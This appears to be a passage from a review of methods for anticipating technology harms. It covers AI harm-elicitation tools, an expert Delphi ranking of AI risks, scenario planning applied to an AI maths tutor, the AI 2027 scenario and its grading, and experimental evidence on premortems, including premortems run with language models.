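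*ECHO* (Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali, 2025) uses short scenarios to collect other people's opinions. The researchers gave 251 students scenarios about biased AI in medical diagnosis or hiring and asked them to choose up to two harms from a list. ChatGPT answered the same questions. When a diagnostic model was too simple to work well for everyone, 80% of the answers about patients included damage to health. When developers had tested hiring software on an unrepresentative group, 72% of the answers about applicants included lost opportunities.

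These answers are reasonable, but a developer could have guessed most of them. The students could not add harms missing from the list, and some chose "technology-facilitated violence" for scenarios that contained no violence. Tantalaki and colleagues therefore treat the results as perceptions, not as objective findings about harm.

### What the evaluations measured

Researchers have tested most of these tools on people who build or study AI.

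| Study and tool | Participants | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herdel and colleagues, ExploreGen | 25 practitioners | Practitioners' own judgement | Rated 94.5% of the risk classifications accurate |
| *BLIP*, first study | Computer science researchers | Own knowledge or an online search | Considered more consequences, of more kinds |
| Wang and colleagues, Farsight | 42 people who build AI applications | Their performance before using it | Better at identifying harms unaided |
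| Tang and colleagues, RiskLens | 21 people with AI experience | Their own earlier plans | Rated their new plans higher on all 11 measures |
| Nahar and colleagues, sticky stories | 29 practitioners | Plain stories | 1.38 new categories of harm per person, against 0.31 |

The 94.5% for ExploreGen measures only whether the tool put a use in the right legal category, and a use that the law treats as high-risk may never hurt anyone. The Farsight result is more encouraging, because participants were better at finding harms on their own after using the tool, so they seem to have learned something from it. AHA! had a less formal test, in which its developers interviewed researchers who specialise in responsible AI.

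The sticky-story study has the best comparison. Each participant completed two parts of a Microsoft fairness form about their own project, the first without stories and the second with either plain or sticky ones. Participants spent an average of 8.3 minutes on the second part with plain stories and 16.6 minutes with sticky ones. The stories were about the same length, so longer texts don't explain the difference, though participants could ask for extra stories and one spent 31 minutes on five of them.

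Everyone did the part without stories first, so the study can't separate the benefit of having a story from that of practice. This doesn't affect the comparison between plain and sticky stories, since both came second. A more serious limitation is that the whole form was about fairness, which left no obvious place for a harm such as fraud. Some of the new categories may also have come straight from the sticky stories, which the system had selected for variety. Even with sticky stories, people listed only 2.31 harms on average.

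Sticky stories may work best on people who don't already care about responsible AI. The type of story made little difference to the five participants who were keen on it before the study. Motivation also matters when judging the other tools, because keen people are more likely to volunteer for a study of responsible AI, and Nahar and colleagues note that earlier evaluations did not control for motivation.

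Two months later, nine participants answered a follow-up survey. The six who had read sticky stories described changes such as recruiting a wider range of people for data collection, while the three who had read plain ones reported little action. The difference is encouraging, but nine people are too few to rely on, and participants who had made changes were probably more likely to reply.

In a test of RiskLens's recommendations, the language model GPT-4o rated the tool's choice of incident above the text-similarity search's in 212 of 246 comparisons (86.2%). But GPT-4o had also supplied the relevance ratings used to train RiskLens, so the result partly shows that the tool had learned to match GPT-4o's ratings. One of the researchers judged 50 of the pairs and agreed with GPT-4o on 86% of them, which supports the result, though an independent judge would have been better. The study of 21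 users had no control group, and people who have just spent an hour or more on a plan may well rate it higher regardless of the tool.

None of these evaluations checked whether the harms people listed later occurred. Tang and colleagues did test RiskLens on products from a later period, and GPT-4o again rated the old incidents RiskLens chose as more relevant to the product, in 85.3% of comparisons. But they did not check what the products went on to do. If a tool helps a team list 12 harms instead of 6, its score in a study that counts ideas will be the same whether all six extra harms later occur or none do.

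Researchers could test coverage with existing records. RiskLens has data on products from May 2023 onwards and incidents up to June 2026. A team could use the tool to list harms from a product's launch description, then compare the list with any incidents that followed. The tool would need a language model and a database that predate those incidents, because a model trained on news from 2025 may already contain information about what went wrong. Many products would have no recorded incidents, so the team might need to test thousands of products, but running the tool on that many descriptions would be cheap and take days instead of years.

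### What 272 experts agreed on

A developer with no time to brainstorm could start from a list that experts have already ranked. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) contains one, produced with the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times without meeting. After each round, they see everyone's ratings and anonymous reasons and can change their own answers. This prevents a famous professor from dominating the discussion and removes disagreements that arise only because people understood a question differently.

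The study ran for three rounds, from September to November 2025. It began with 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed every round. They considered 24 categories of AI risk, but rated the severity only of those they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. These were the top five if nobody added new safeguards:

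| Risk | Average severity, from 1 to 5 | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities of AI systems | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

Only 0.05 points separate the first risk from the fifth, so their order means very little. The ranking also depends on the question asked. Relying too much on AI ranked 20th for severity, but 8th when all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most.

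The experts agreed more clearly about who was exposed to the risks and who should deal with them. Saeri and colleagues declared a consensus on these questions only if more than 60% of answers on a five-point scale matched the median and at least 90% were within one point of it. For most risks, the experts agreed by this strict rule that the companies developing general-purpose AI bear a high degree of responsibility. Who ought to act is partly a question of values, though, so no later event could prove the panel right or wrong about it.

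On questions of fact, experts can come to agree more closely without becoming more accurate. Suppose the true chance of some harm is 5%, and three experts first estimate it at 10%, 20% and 30%. After reading each other's reasons, they move to 18%, 20% and 22%. Their estimates are now much closer together, but the average is still 20%. A panel of chemists in 1960 would not have discovered the danger of CFCs, however many rounds they went through. The AI experts also worked from a ready-made list of 24 categories, so the study can't show what that list leaves out.

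The panel may have been unusually worried, since people who fear AI are more likely to answer a long survey about its dangers. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the percentages as a summary of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies. They add that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do. The specialists may still be right, since specialists predicted AI progress more accurately than superforecasters in the 2022 tournament.

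The estimates can at least be checked against events. The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks a 10% or greater chance of catastrophe by September 2030. If the risks were independent, the chance of one or more catastrophes would be at least 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against such calculations, because the risks are probably linked and they did not ask the panel about the combined chance. But the expected number of risks that turn catastrophic is at least 18 × 10%, or 1.8, whether or not the risks are linked. The number of separate disasters could be smaller, since an AI-designed biological weapon would count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

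Even in 2030 the comparison may not show how accurate these figures were, because they assume that nobody adds safeguards. When the experts assumed "pragmatic" safeguards instead, they lowered their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities from 21.5% to about 12%. They did not have to specify the safeguards, so if five years pass without a catastrophe, it could be as hard to tell whether safeguards worked or the risk was overestimated as it was when few computers failed at the start of 2000.

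## Trials of scenario exercises

The Delphi panel rated 24 risks one at a time, but harm often comes from several changes at once, which a scenario exercise can examine together. Government agencies in the United States and France began running such exercises in the 1950s. Companies took notice after 1973, when Royal Dutch Shell, which already used scenarios, coped well with a sudden rise in oil prices. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) reports that by 1981, 38% of the Fortune 1000, a list of the largest American companies, said they used the method.

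### The procedure, applied to an AI tutor

Suppose a school system wants an AI tutor to help pupils aged 11 to 14 with maths. The supplier offers a five-year contract, and the schools would pay for it by dismissing the human tutors who help pupils who have fallen behind. The standard exercise has six steps:

1. Fix the question. Should the schools sign the five-year contract and dismiss the human tutors?
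2. List the driving forces, meaning the things that could change how the plan turns out. The planners list how pupils use the tutor, what the law allows, the price of AI, the supply of maths teachers, the design of exams and the opinions of parents.
3. Choose the two forces that are both very important and very uncertain. Teacher supply is important, but the schools can predict it fairly well from the number of trainees, so it is the same in every future. The planners choose pupils' behaviour and the law.
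4. Write four futures, one for each combination of outcomes.
5. Test the plan in each future.
6. Name early signs that would show which future is arriving.

| | The government allows AI tutors | The government bans them after three years |
|---|---|---|
| **Pupils use the tutor to practise** | Exam results improve and the schools save money | The schools lose help that was working, have no human tutors left and owe two more years' fees |
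| **Pupils use it to get answers** | Homework marks rise while exam results fall | Exam results have already fallen, and the schools owe two more years' fees |

The plan succeeds only in the top left-hand future. The planners might therefore prefer a yearly contract that costs 15% more, and keep half the human tutors. This revised plan would be worse than the original if everything went well, but tolerable in all four futures. Planners call such a plan robust. It also follows Collingridge's advice to choose technologies that people can cheaply correct. The early signs might be a widening gap between homework marks and marks in supervised tests, and a draft law on AI in schools. Trials of real AI tutors could reduce the uncertainty about pupils, but not about the law.

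Choosing only two forces keeps the work manageable, because six forces with two possible outcomes each would give 64 futures to write. But the four futures that two forces give can leave out a lot. None of them includes a pupil who tells the tutor late one night that somebody at home is hitting them. If nobody at the meeting thinks of the tutor as something children might confide in, this won't be on the list of forces, and the later steps are unlikely to add it.

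Some workshops look for side effects more directly. In a method called Future Ripples, participants start with a "what if" and write down its consequences, then the consequences of those, and so on. For the tutor, they might write that pupils use it to get answers, so teachers can no longer tell from homework who is struggling, so they give extra help to the wrong pupils. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Speculating the Impacts of Mediated Social Touch Technology*, used this method with 24 people to examine devices that record and reproduce touch, such as a hug from a distant partner. The participants included potential users, touch-technology researchers, and professionals from fields such as law, psychology and dance. They raised problems such as remote physical harassment and how people could consent to a touch that somebody might store and replay. These concerns are sensible, but the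 study had no comparison group, and it is too early to check which of them will matter.

### How the exercises change decisions

Phadnis and colleagues studied working professionals in three one-day workshops for American transport agencies, which were considering investments in roads, railways and ports for the next 30 years. The professionals first gave their opinion of each investment. They then split into groups, and each group spent the morning reading about one possible future, watching a video about it and discussing what the region would need. Each person then divided 100 points among the investments and vetoed one to three as wasteful. After lunch, the groups compared results, looking for investments that were useful in most futures and wasteful in none.

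By the end of the day, 55% of the experts' judgements at a state transport department and 69% at a port had changed, either in the recommendation or in how confident the expert was. Average confidence at the port barely changed, from 81.1% to 81.4%. At a federal agency, 27 experts chose between funding specific projects and keeping their options open to various degrees. The share of answers favouring the least flexible option fell from 65% to 50%.

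There was no control group, because the agencies wanted every expert's advice. Some judgements would probably have changed even if the experts had only answered the same questions twice. Random changes of mind should roughly cancel out, though, so they explain the shift towards flexibility less well. But the experts had spent the day hearing how investments could fail in some futures, and the questionnaire identified the flexible options, so some may have given the answer they thought was wanted. The 351 pairs of answers also came from only 27 people, which makes the result less certain than the statistical test suggests.

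*Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (2017) reports a similar result from an experiment with a comparison group. Participants recommended a strategy for managing a fishery, using a decision tool that presented either scenarios or forecasts. Both groups explored the options in a similar way, but those with scenarios chose robust strategies significantly more often. Whether those choices were better depends on what was given up for robustness. For example, a school system could pay 15% more every year for a flexible contract and never need the flexibility.

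When Phadnis and colleagues searched for earlier experiments, they found only three, all with students. After using scenarios, business students in one experiment became less confident in their estimates, while psychology students in another became more confident. The third, *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013), tested 252 graduate management students and found that scenario planning reduced the framing effect. This could help the chatbot company's directors when they vote on a delay. It also found that scenarios improved decisions more than traditional planning tools did. But Phadnis and colleagues point out that the students rated the quality of their own decisions, and someone who has just completed an elaborate exercise has a reason to think well of the result.

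Scenario exercises can also introduce bias. *There Is No Such Thing As Unbiased Scenario Planning* describes laboratory and field studies in which managers, executives and postgraduates saw real but one-sided material about the business environment. This material could dramatically change the scenarios they wrote, so the school system should not let the tutor's supplier prepare the briefing pack.

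Scenario exercises may have the least effect on the people who most need to change their minds. In the transport workshops, experts who started out completely certain changed only about 36% of their judgements after working with one future. At the state department, those who had been less certain changed almost 70%. Part of this gap is automatic, because someone who is already completely certain can't become more certain. Healey and Hodgkinson (2024), in *Overcoming strategic persistence*, found something similar in a business game that players could win only by abandoning their old strategy. Players who imagined several futures were more likely to switch, but the exercise helped less if the old strategy had been very successful.

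NASA's Johnson Space Center had a long record of success when its new director asked for a twenty-year strategy in 2005. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) summarises how a team from outside the leadership wrote three scenarios, including one in which the centre linked NASA with private companies and foreign partners. Many of the centre's leaders thought private human spaceflight was unrealistic, and they rejected the scenarios in 2006. By the time SpaceX carried NASA astronauts to the space station in 2020, the centre had taken up the idea of linking NASA with private industry, and Chermack and colleagues give the exercise some of the credit. The exercise may deserve it, but the growth of private spaceflight would have pushed the centre in the same direction anyway. The people who wrote the history,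 one of them a NASA insider, also knew how things had turned out.

An organisation can also produce scenarios without using them to make decisions. Chermack and colleagues describe a study of 24 large Australian companies that published climate scenarios. Most gave little detail about how they had built the scenarios or used them in decisions, and their assumptions varied so much that companies had room to choose favourable futures. Chermack and colleagues favour the method and want companies to use it properly. *Scenario Thinking*, a history of the method, challenges its usefulness for business strategy.

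### Probabilities that add up to 158%

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent two decades collecting forecasts from 284 political and economic experts, found that scenarios could make their judgement worse. He asked experts to imagine various futures for Canada, including its break-up, and for the Japanese economy. Only one of the possible outcomes could happen, so their probabilities should have added up to 100%. According to Econlib (2006), the experts' totals were about 100% before the exercise, but afterwards the average total for Canada was 158%. The experts also raised their probabilities for events that did not occur.

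That second finding is weaker than it seems. Canada did not break up, but 49.4% of Quebec's voters chose sovereignty in a 1995 referendum, so assigning a fairly high probability to a breakup was not foolish. The total of 158%, however, was a mistake regardless of what happened in Canada.

Tetlock explains this by saying that detail makes a story feel more likely, although every added detail can only make it less likely. If Quebec has a 20% chance of leaving Canada, and Alberta then has a 30% chance of joining the United States, the chance of both is only 6%. But a reader who can picture Alberta's negotiations may find the whole story easier to believe. In *Everybody’s an Expert*, a review of Tetlock's book, Menand writes that people would pay more for insurance that covered hospital treatment for "all accidents and diseases" than for insurance that covered it for any reason. Support theory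 predicts the same thing.

The experts who usually forecast better were the most affected. Tetlock called people who draw on many ideas "foxes" and people who explain the world with one big theory "hedgehogs". *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment* (Tschoegl and Armstrong, 2007) confirms that foxes usually made more accurate forecasts, but that more foxes than hedgehogs gave probabilities adding up to more than 100%. Unlike hedgehogs, who dismiss strange futures, foxes consider them seriously, as the organisers of a scenario exercise would want.

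Correcting the total afterwards would not fully solve the problem. Suppose the school board gives its four futures chances of 70%, 40%, 30% and 20%, a total of 160%. Dividing each figure by 1.6 would bring the total to 100%. But if the first future scored highest because its author wrote the best story, its new figure of 44% would still be too high.

Advocates of scenarios reply that Tetlock tested them on a task they were not designed for. Chermack and colleagues say the purpose of scenarios is to help managers prepare "without trying to predict the future". On this view, the school board should use the ban scenario to find weaknesses in its contract, without deciding how likely a ban is. This is a good answer to the charge of inaccuracy, but people may not distinguish what is plausible from what is probable. Derbyshire (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for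 Surprises*, describes an experiment in which participants chose extreme values for the forces in a scenario exercise. Participants told to keep the values "probable" chose values similar to those chosen by participants told only to keep them "plausible". The board will also eventually need some idea of the odds, because it has to decide whether protection against a ban is worth 15% more a year.

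Training can reduce the damage. In a forecasting tournament that began in 2011, Mellers, Ungar, Tetlock and colleagues randomly assigned 1,593 people to groups with different training (*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, 2014). Scenario training took about 45 minutes and taught people to imagine more possibilities, but also warned them not to let probabilities add up to more than 100%. Probability training taught people to start from how often similar events had happened and to average several estimates.

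The researchers scored each forecast by adding up the squared errors for all the possible outcomes. If someone gives an event a 90% chance and it happens, the score is (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02. If it doesn't happen, the score is 1.62, so lower is better. These were the average scores for forecasts made in the first week of a question:

| | No training | Scenario training | Probability training |
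|---|---|---|---|
| Worked alone | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Worked alone but saw others' forecasts | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Worked in a team | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.35 |

Over the whole year, scenario training was significantly better than none, and probability training was significantly better than scenario training. But in the last week of a question, teams with scenario training scored slightly worse than untrained ones (0.24 against 0.22, where lower is better). The training also included warnings, so the tournament can't show whether imagining scenarios helped or only the warnings did. Because the organisers chose the questions, the scores don't measure whether scenario training helps people think of effects that nobody has asked about.

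Tetlock and Scoblic (2021) recommend combining scenarios with forecasts. RAND, an American research institute, and the forecasting platform Metaculus have developed a way to do this. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting* applies it to how AI will change now that agents are available as desktop products. As in the standard exercise, participants look for forces that are both important and uncertain, but they also bring in forecasters. The school board could do the same by asking forecasters for the chance that homework marks will be ten points above test marks by June. That is much easier to estimate and check than the chance of an entire scenario.

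### AI 2027 and other AI scenarios

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is one of the best-known AI scenarios. It describes AI systems that increasingly take over AI research, in a single story that splits into two endings. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote an earlier scenario in 2021, before joining OpenAI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggests that a reader who missed the date could take the earlier scenario for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the next four years. CFG, a think tank in Brussels, contrasts the 2021 scenario with sets of several futures, such as Shell's, because it follows one path and deals only with advanced AI. Unlike the standard exercise, *AI 2027* also contains many dated predictions, so it can be scored.

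AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), by two of the scenario's authors, put progress on the measurable predictions at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, a development expected after ten months would take just over fifteen. Overestimating the pace was unusual, since most forecasters have underestimated recent AI progress.

The average does not show why individual scores were high or low. In a comment on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders explained that the score for how much AI speeds up AI research was very low mainly because the authors had changed their estimate of how much AI was already speeding it up in April 2025. The 80% score for company finances averaged stock-market-style valuations with revenue, which was running ahead of the scenario.

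*AI 2027 Tracker*, the work of an outside reader, also followed 53 of the predictions. About a year after publication, it counted 27 (51%) as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track. Only 14 (26%) were confirmed, and nine could not yet be tested. The 26% figure better indicates how often the scenario had been right, while the 51% figure better indicates whether events were still following it.

In April 2026 the AI Futures Project used the evidence to update its forecasts, and Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that could fully automate coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. This is an advantage of writing down dates, since a vague scenario would have left nothing to correct. But all of these scores measure accuracy. Nobody compared readers of *AI 2027* with similar people who had not read it to see whether the readers planned better or noticed more side effects. If Tetlock is right about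 detail, such a vivid story may also have made readers think the events more likely than its authors did.

Simulation games let people act out a possible future. Kokotajlo's team ran about 25 tabletop exercises while preparing *AI 2027*, with players taking roles such as the American president, the head of an AI company or the AI itself. In 2025, the facilitators of another game, Intelligence Rising, published their observations from 43 sessions. They reported that races between developers were destabilising, that players often made international agreements but struggled to keep them, and that cybersecurity mattered a great deal. Players may well have learned these things too, but the facilitators relied on their own experience of the games and did not test players before and after. The results also depend on a game's rules. If the rules reward whoever builds the most powerful AI first, players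 are likely to race in all 43 sessions, and those races are weak evidence that governments would do the same.

### Nordmann's objection

Scenario exercises are an important part of anticipatory governance, an approach in which researchers, officials and the public explore where a new technology might lead while they can still change its course. In *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*, the philosopher Nordmann objects that trying too hard to imagine the future can stop people from seeing what is already happening. His example is fracking, the extraction of oil and gas by breaking rock with high-pressure fluid. The idea was not new, but it surprised policymakers because they expected the latest scientific breakthroughs to determine where energy would come from.

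Nordmann also argues that a new technology changes the people who use it, so we can't judge a distant future on behalf of those who will live in it. A parent today might be horrified that a 12-year-old confides in an AI tutor, while a parent in 2050 who grew up with one might not mind. Nordmann calls it paternalistic to judge their technology by our values. This objection is reasonable for friendship or privacy in 2050, but much less so for a five-year contract, or for harms such as cancer that people will surely still want to avoid.

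Nordmann does not object to preparing for events similar to ones that have happened before, as when firefighters train for an airliner crashing into a nuclear power station or learner drivers expect a child to run after a ball. He also welcomes imagined societies if people treat them as proposals to accept or reject, not as futures already on their way. He would probably tell the school board to read the supplier's plans, find out what became of earlier classroom technology and decide what homework is for.

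David Guston, a leading advocate of anticipatory governance, has answered that an "ethical ostrich" who ignores the future to focus on the present may help to perpetuate present injustices. He also describes anticipation as practice, more like exercise in a gym than prophecy. This view is quite close to Nordmann's example of firefighters, who can train for an airliner crash without knowing when it will happen.

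The fracking example is also weaker evidence against scenarios than Nordmann suggests. The experts' list of forces had a gap that including old techniques as well as new ones might have filled. The historical record has gaps too, since no earlier case involving a gas had given chemists reason to worry about the ozone layer. But Nordmann may be right that attention is limited, and an experiment could test this. Researchers could give two groups of school officials the same supplier's contract, have one group spend the morning writing scenarios and the other reading the contract closely, and count how many of the contract's existing problems each group finds.

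## Trials of premortems

A scenario exercise can take a day or more, but a premortem usually fits into a morning. The psychologist Gary Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, set out the procedure for managers:

1. The leader briefs the team on the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. For a few minutes, each person silently writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, especially reasons they would normally think it unwise to mention.
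4. Everyone reads out one reason at a time, starting with the project manager, until the team has recorded them all.
5. The project manager goes through the list later and looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

For the AI tutor, the leader might say that it is the second year of the five-year contract and the tutor has been a disaster. A maths teacher writes that pupils copied the answers, the finance officer that the supplier went bankrupt, and a deputy head that the pilot went badly and nobody dared to tell the director. The project manager can then ask to see the pilot results before anyone signs the contract.

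EFCOG's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification* (2017) describes a more theatrical version used by contractors at American nuclear sites. The facilitator tells the team that the project ran far over budget, that there are many lawsuits, and that former colleagues avoid eye contact in the street. This may help people take the failure seriously. But it may also lead them to explain the overspending and lawsuits and overlook other kinds of trouble, much as the students given the pruned fault tree kept to the branches they were shown.

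### Why it might work

A premortem asks people to imagine that a project has already failed and to explain why, so they can't answer "not much", as they could if asked what might go wrong. Psychologists call imagining that a future event has already happened "prospective hindsight". It uses hindsight bias, since a failure is easier to explain when it seems to have happened.

Klein also argues that premortems make it easier to dissent. People often keep quiet about a plan's weaknesses because they don't want to seem disloyal, but in a premortem, finding weaknesses is the task. In one of Klein's examples, a team held a premortem on software it was preparing for military planners. A member who had said nothing in a long earlier meeting pointed out that one algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The algorithm's developers already had a much faster shortcut, which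 they had been reluctant to mention.

In this example, one team member knew about the problem and others knew the solution, so the team did not need to discover anything. If people often stay silent in this way, premortems could do a lot of good, but they would do it by getting people to share what they already know.

### The 30% figure

Klein cited a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington in support of the method. He wrote that prospective hindsight "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". People who recommend premortems still repeat this figure.

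Mitchell and colleagues found that people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. They did not assess the quality of the reasons, so, as Jason Collins points out in *The premortem*, the study did not show that people identified reasons more "correctly".

Nor does the study show that a premortem improves coverage, because that depends on how many of the extra problems later occur.

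### Effects on confidence

In 2010 Klein, Beth Veinott and Sterling Wiggins asked 178 university students to assess a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu epidemic. One group did a premortem. According to *Team Performance and Reducing Risk* (Dickinson, 2018), the others listed pros and cons, listed only cons, wrote a critique, or served as a control group. The premortem lowered confidence in the plan about twice as much as either kind of list did. The students then suggested solutions, and confidence rose most in the premortem group, perhaps partly because it had fallen furthest.

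A fall in confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident before. If the plan had a 60% chance of working, students whose confidence fell from 80% to 65% became more realistic, but those whose confidence fell from 60% to 45% became less realistic. Nobody carried out the plan, so there was no correct figure to compare with the students' estimates.

In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott found a similar effect with a more familiar problem. They gave 53 students an email from their university saying that, after a possible security breach, they had five days to change their passwords. Students who imagined that this plan had failed lost more confidence in it than students who imagined success or did an unrelated task. In a second experiment, with 43 students, those who did the premortem in groups lost about as much confidence as those who did it alone.

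The second result suggests that the effect on confidence doesn't depend on hearing colleagues' doubts. But the experiment is a poor test of Klein's argument about dissent, because students who criticise a university email don't risk offending a boss.

Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, in *Problems with Premortems*, looked for side effects of the premortem itself. In four studies, 2,345 people predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set a health goal, or said how many anagrams they would solve. Some then imagined a bad outcome and gave at least two reasons for it. Others imagined a good outcome, imagined the outcome without being told whether it was good or bad, or did nothing.

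The premortem reduced overconfidence, especially compared with imagining success. But people who did one were more likely to blame causes outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, than their own skill or effort. They were no more likely than the other participants to do anything to improve their results.

Blaming outside causes is sometimes reasonable, since somebody who predicts a basketball result has no influence over the players. The habit would be more harmful in the school system, where managers might list a change in the law and the supplier's bankruptcy but leave out their own decision to dismiss the human tutors. Klein's procedure may reduce this danger because a team includes people who will readily name each other's mistakes, whereas the participants in these studies were explaining only their own failures.

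### Effects on the list of risks

Dickinson summarises an experiment with 111 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms, reported in Trotman, Simnett and Khalifa's *Impact of the Type of Audit Team Discussions on Auditors' Generation of Material Frauds* (2009). Auditors who used a premortem to think of possible frauds produced more and better ideas than those who brainstormed.

It is less clear whether a premortem works better than other ways of asking about failure. At Michigan Technological University, 72 people evaluated their own group's plan for an engineering task, using either a premortem or a method in which they considered the worst case. The two methods did not differ significantly in the number of reasons for failure they produced, but they did differ in the kinds of reasons. In a further experiment, 82 people evaluated a complicated and unfamiliar plan, and the premortem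 produced more reasons. A premortem may help most when people don't know the plan well, but two experiments can't establish that.

In the most useful trial, published in 2016, David Gallop and colleagues randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six, and trained each team in either premortems or brainstorming. Every team then had 45 minutes to examine a plan to improve a torpedo by adding a fuse that would set it off near a ship, not only when it hit one.

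Senior academics scored the teams' work without knowing which method each team had used. A risk counted as "quality" if it scored above 70 for both creativity and plausibility. The premortem teams found significantly more quality risks and made better changes to the plan. *How to Catch a Black Swan*, Gallop's dissertation on the experiment, reports that the premortem was superior in three of its hypothesis tests.

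However, creativity is an odd requirement for a list of risks. Most of the incidents that the antibiotic teams failed to list were as ordinary as "a nurse forgets a dose", which would get a low mark for creativity.

Gallop's other test avoids this problem. The torpedo plan came from a real project, in which some rare and very damaging problems had surprised the engineers. The academics checked whether each team had named those problems, and the premortem teams had done so more often. Of these trials, this test comes closest to measuring coverage.

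This is still limited evidence. Each team had four to six people, which means there were 17 to 25 teams, so only about ten used each method, and they all examined the same plan. Some of the participants worked in defence and may have known the history of torpedo fuses. Random assignment should have spread them fairly evenly between the methods, but with so few teams, one method could easily have ended up with more of them.

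EFCOG has much more data from actual projects, but no comparison group. Over almost eight years, teams at the Savannah River nuclear site in South Carolina held 39 premortems and listed 1,232 risks, an average of 32 each. Project managers later compiled formal risk registers, often after reviewing the work stage by stage. Of the 425 risks in these registers, 313 (74%) came from the premortems and the rest from the later reviews.

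The 74% compares one list of predictions with another. It leaves out any risk that neither list contained, so it doesn't measure what share of all the risks the premortem found. The order also favoured the premortem, because the later reviews got credit only for risks that were not already on the list. If a review could have found 300 of the 425 risks by itself, holding it first would have given it a score of 71%.

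### Whether plans change, and whether they work

A longer list of risks helps only if somebody acts on it. Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, followed ten teams, 68 people in all, through a year-long project to make a video game. The teams held premortems early on and found an average of 17.8 reasons for failure and 16.7 ways to prevent it. A common worry was that the game was too complicated, with too many levels or branching stories, but few teams then simplified their game.

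They may have been right to keep their designs, since ambition can be worth the risk. But a team could also agree that a project is too big and then carry on, feeling that it has dealt with the problem. The last step in Klein's procedure leaves the plan to the project manager, who may be the person most attached to it.

A study of 187 undergraduates by Luth, Flinchbaugh and Crawford was more encouraging. Dickinson reports that student teams that held a premortem became better at seeing things from each other's point of view and took steps during the term to improve their results.

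Field exercises with 52 US Army cadets gave more direct evidence about whether plans worked. Small teams completed six short, timed challenges, using a quick premortem for half of them and the usual military method of checking a plan for the other half. With the premortem, teams committed fewer fouls and were less likely to fixate on one approach, and they took no longer to plan or to finish.

This trial has a great advantage over the epidemic experiment, because the cadets carried out their plans and the researchers could see what happened. But a team that gets stuck on an obstacle course knows it within minutes. The results provide little evidence about harms that take years to appear or that fall on people outside the team.

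| Trial | Participants | Main outcomes | Any check against real events? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veinott, Klein and Wiggins | 178 students | Confidence | No |
| Keysor and colleagues | 53 and 43 students | Confidence | No |
| Gandhi and colleagues | 2,345 people | Confidence, kinds of reasons, action taken | Not for the reasons |
| Trotman and colleagues | 111 auditors | Number and quality of possible frauds | No |
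| Gallop and colleagues | 101 managers and engineers | Quality of risks and of changes to the plan | Yes, one past project |
| Roose and colleagues | 68 game developers | Number of reasons, changes to the plan | No |
| Army field exercises | 52 cadets | Fouls and fixation | Yes, how well the plans worked |

### Premortems by language models

Language models make it much easier to test predictions against events. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025), Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues asked four models from 2024 to estimate the chances of 100 events, such as the company X going bankrupt that year. They tried 37 changes to the instructions, including a premortem. The researchers included Tetlock and Mellers, who had worked on the earlier forecasting tournament.

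The models' average squared errors were between 0.21 and 0.23, where lower is better. In the main analysis, the premortem reduced the error by 0.008, which could easily have been luck. A simpler analysis found a reduction of 0.013, which would have been significant by the usual test if the premortem had been the only change tried. But testing 37 useless instructions would produce about two significant results by chance, and the premortem's effect was no longer significant after a correction for this.

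A premortem is meant to produce reasons, but these scores measure only probabilities. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) studied the reasons by asking models to predict which factual questions their own forecasts would disagree about, then comparing the predictions with the disagreements in the finished forecasts. For one basketball game, a model predicted disagreement about free throws, but the forecasts differed over how often one team had forced its opponents to lose the ball in an earlier game.

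The researchers grouped similar questions and counted the groups that contained both a prediction and an actual disagreement. Across 59 basketball games, 13.4% of groups did, compared with the 39.2% expected if the labels "prediction" and "disagreement" had been shuffled at random. For 15 events in politics, economics and science, the corresponding figures were 39.9% and 70.9%. A premortem was one of 11 instructions used for those 15 events, but the researchers pooled the results, so the premortem may have done better or worse than the other instructions.

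For those events, the models also made their predictions without seeing the web searches behind the forecasts. That can't explain the results for the basketball games, where the models had read the same scouting reports. Still, Reber and colleagues tested mostly small models, and they compared the predictions with the models' later reasoning, not with what decided the game, where free throws, for example, may have mattered more than any of the forecasts suggested.

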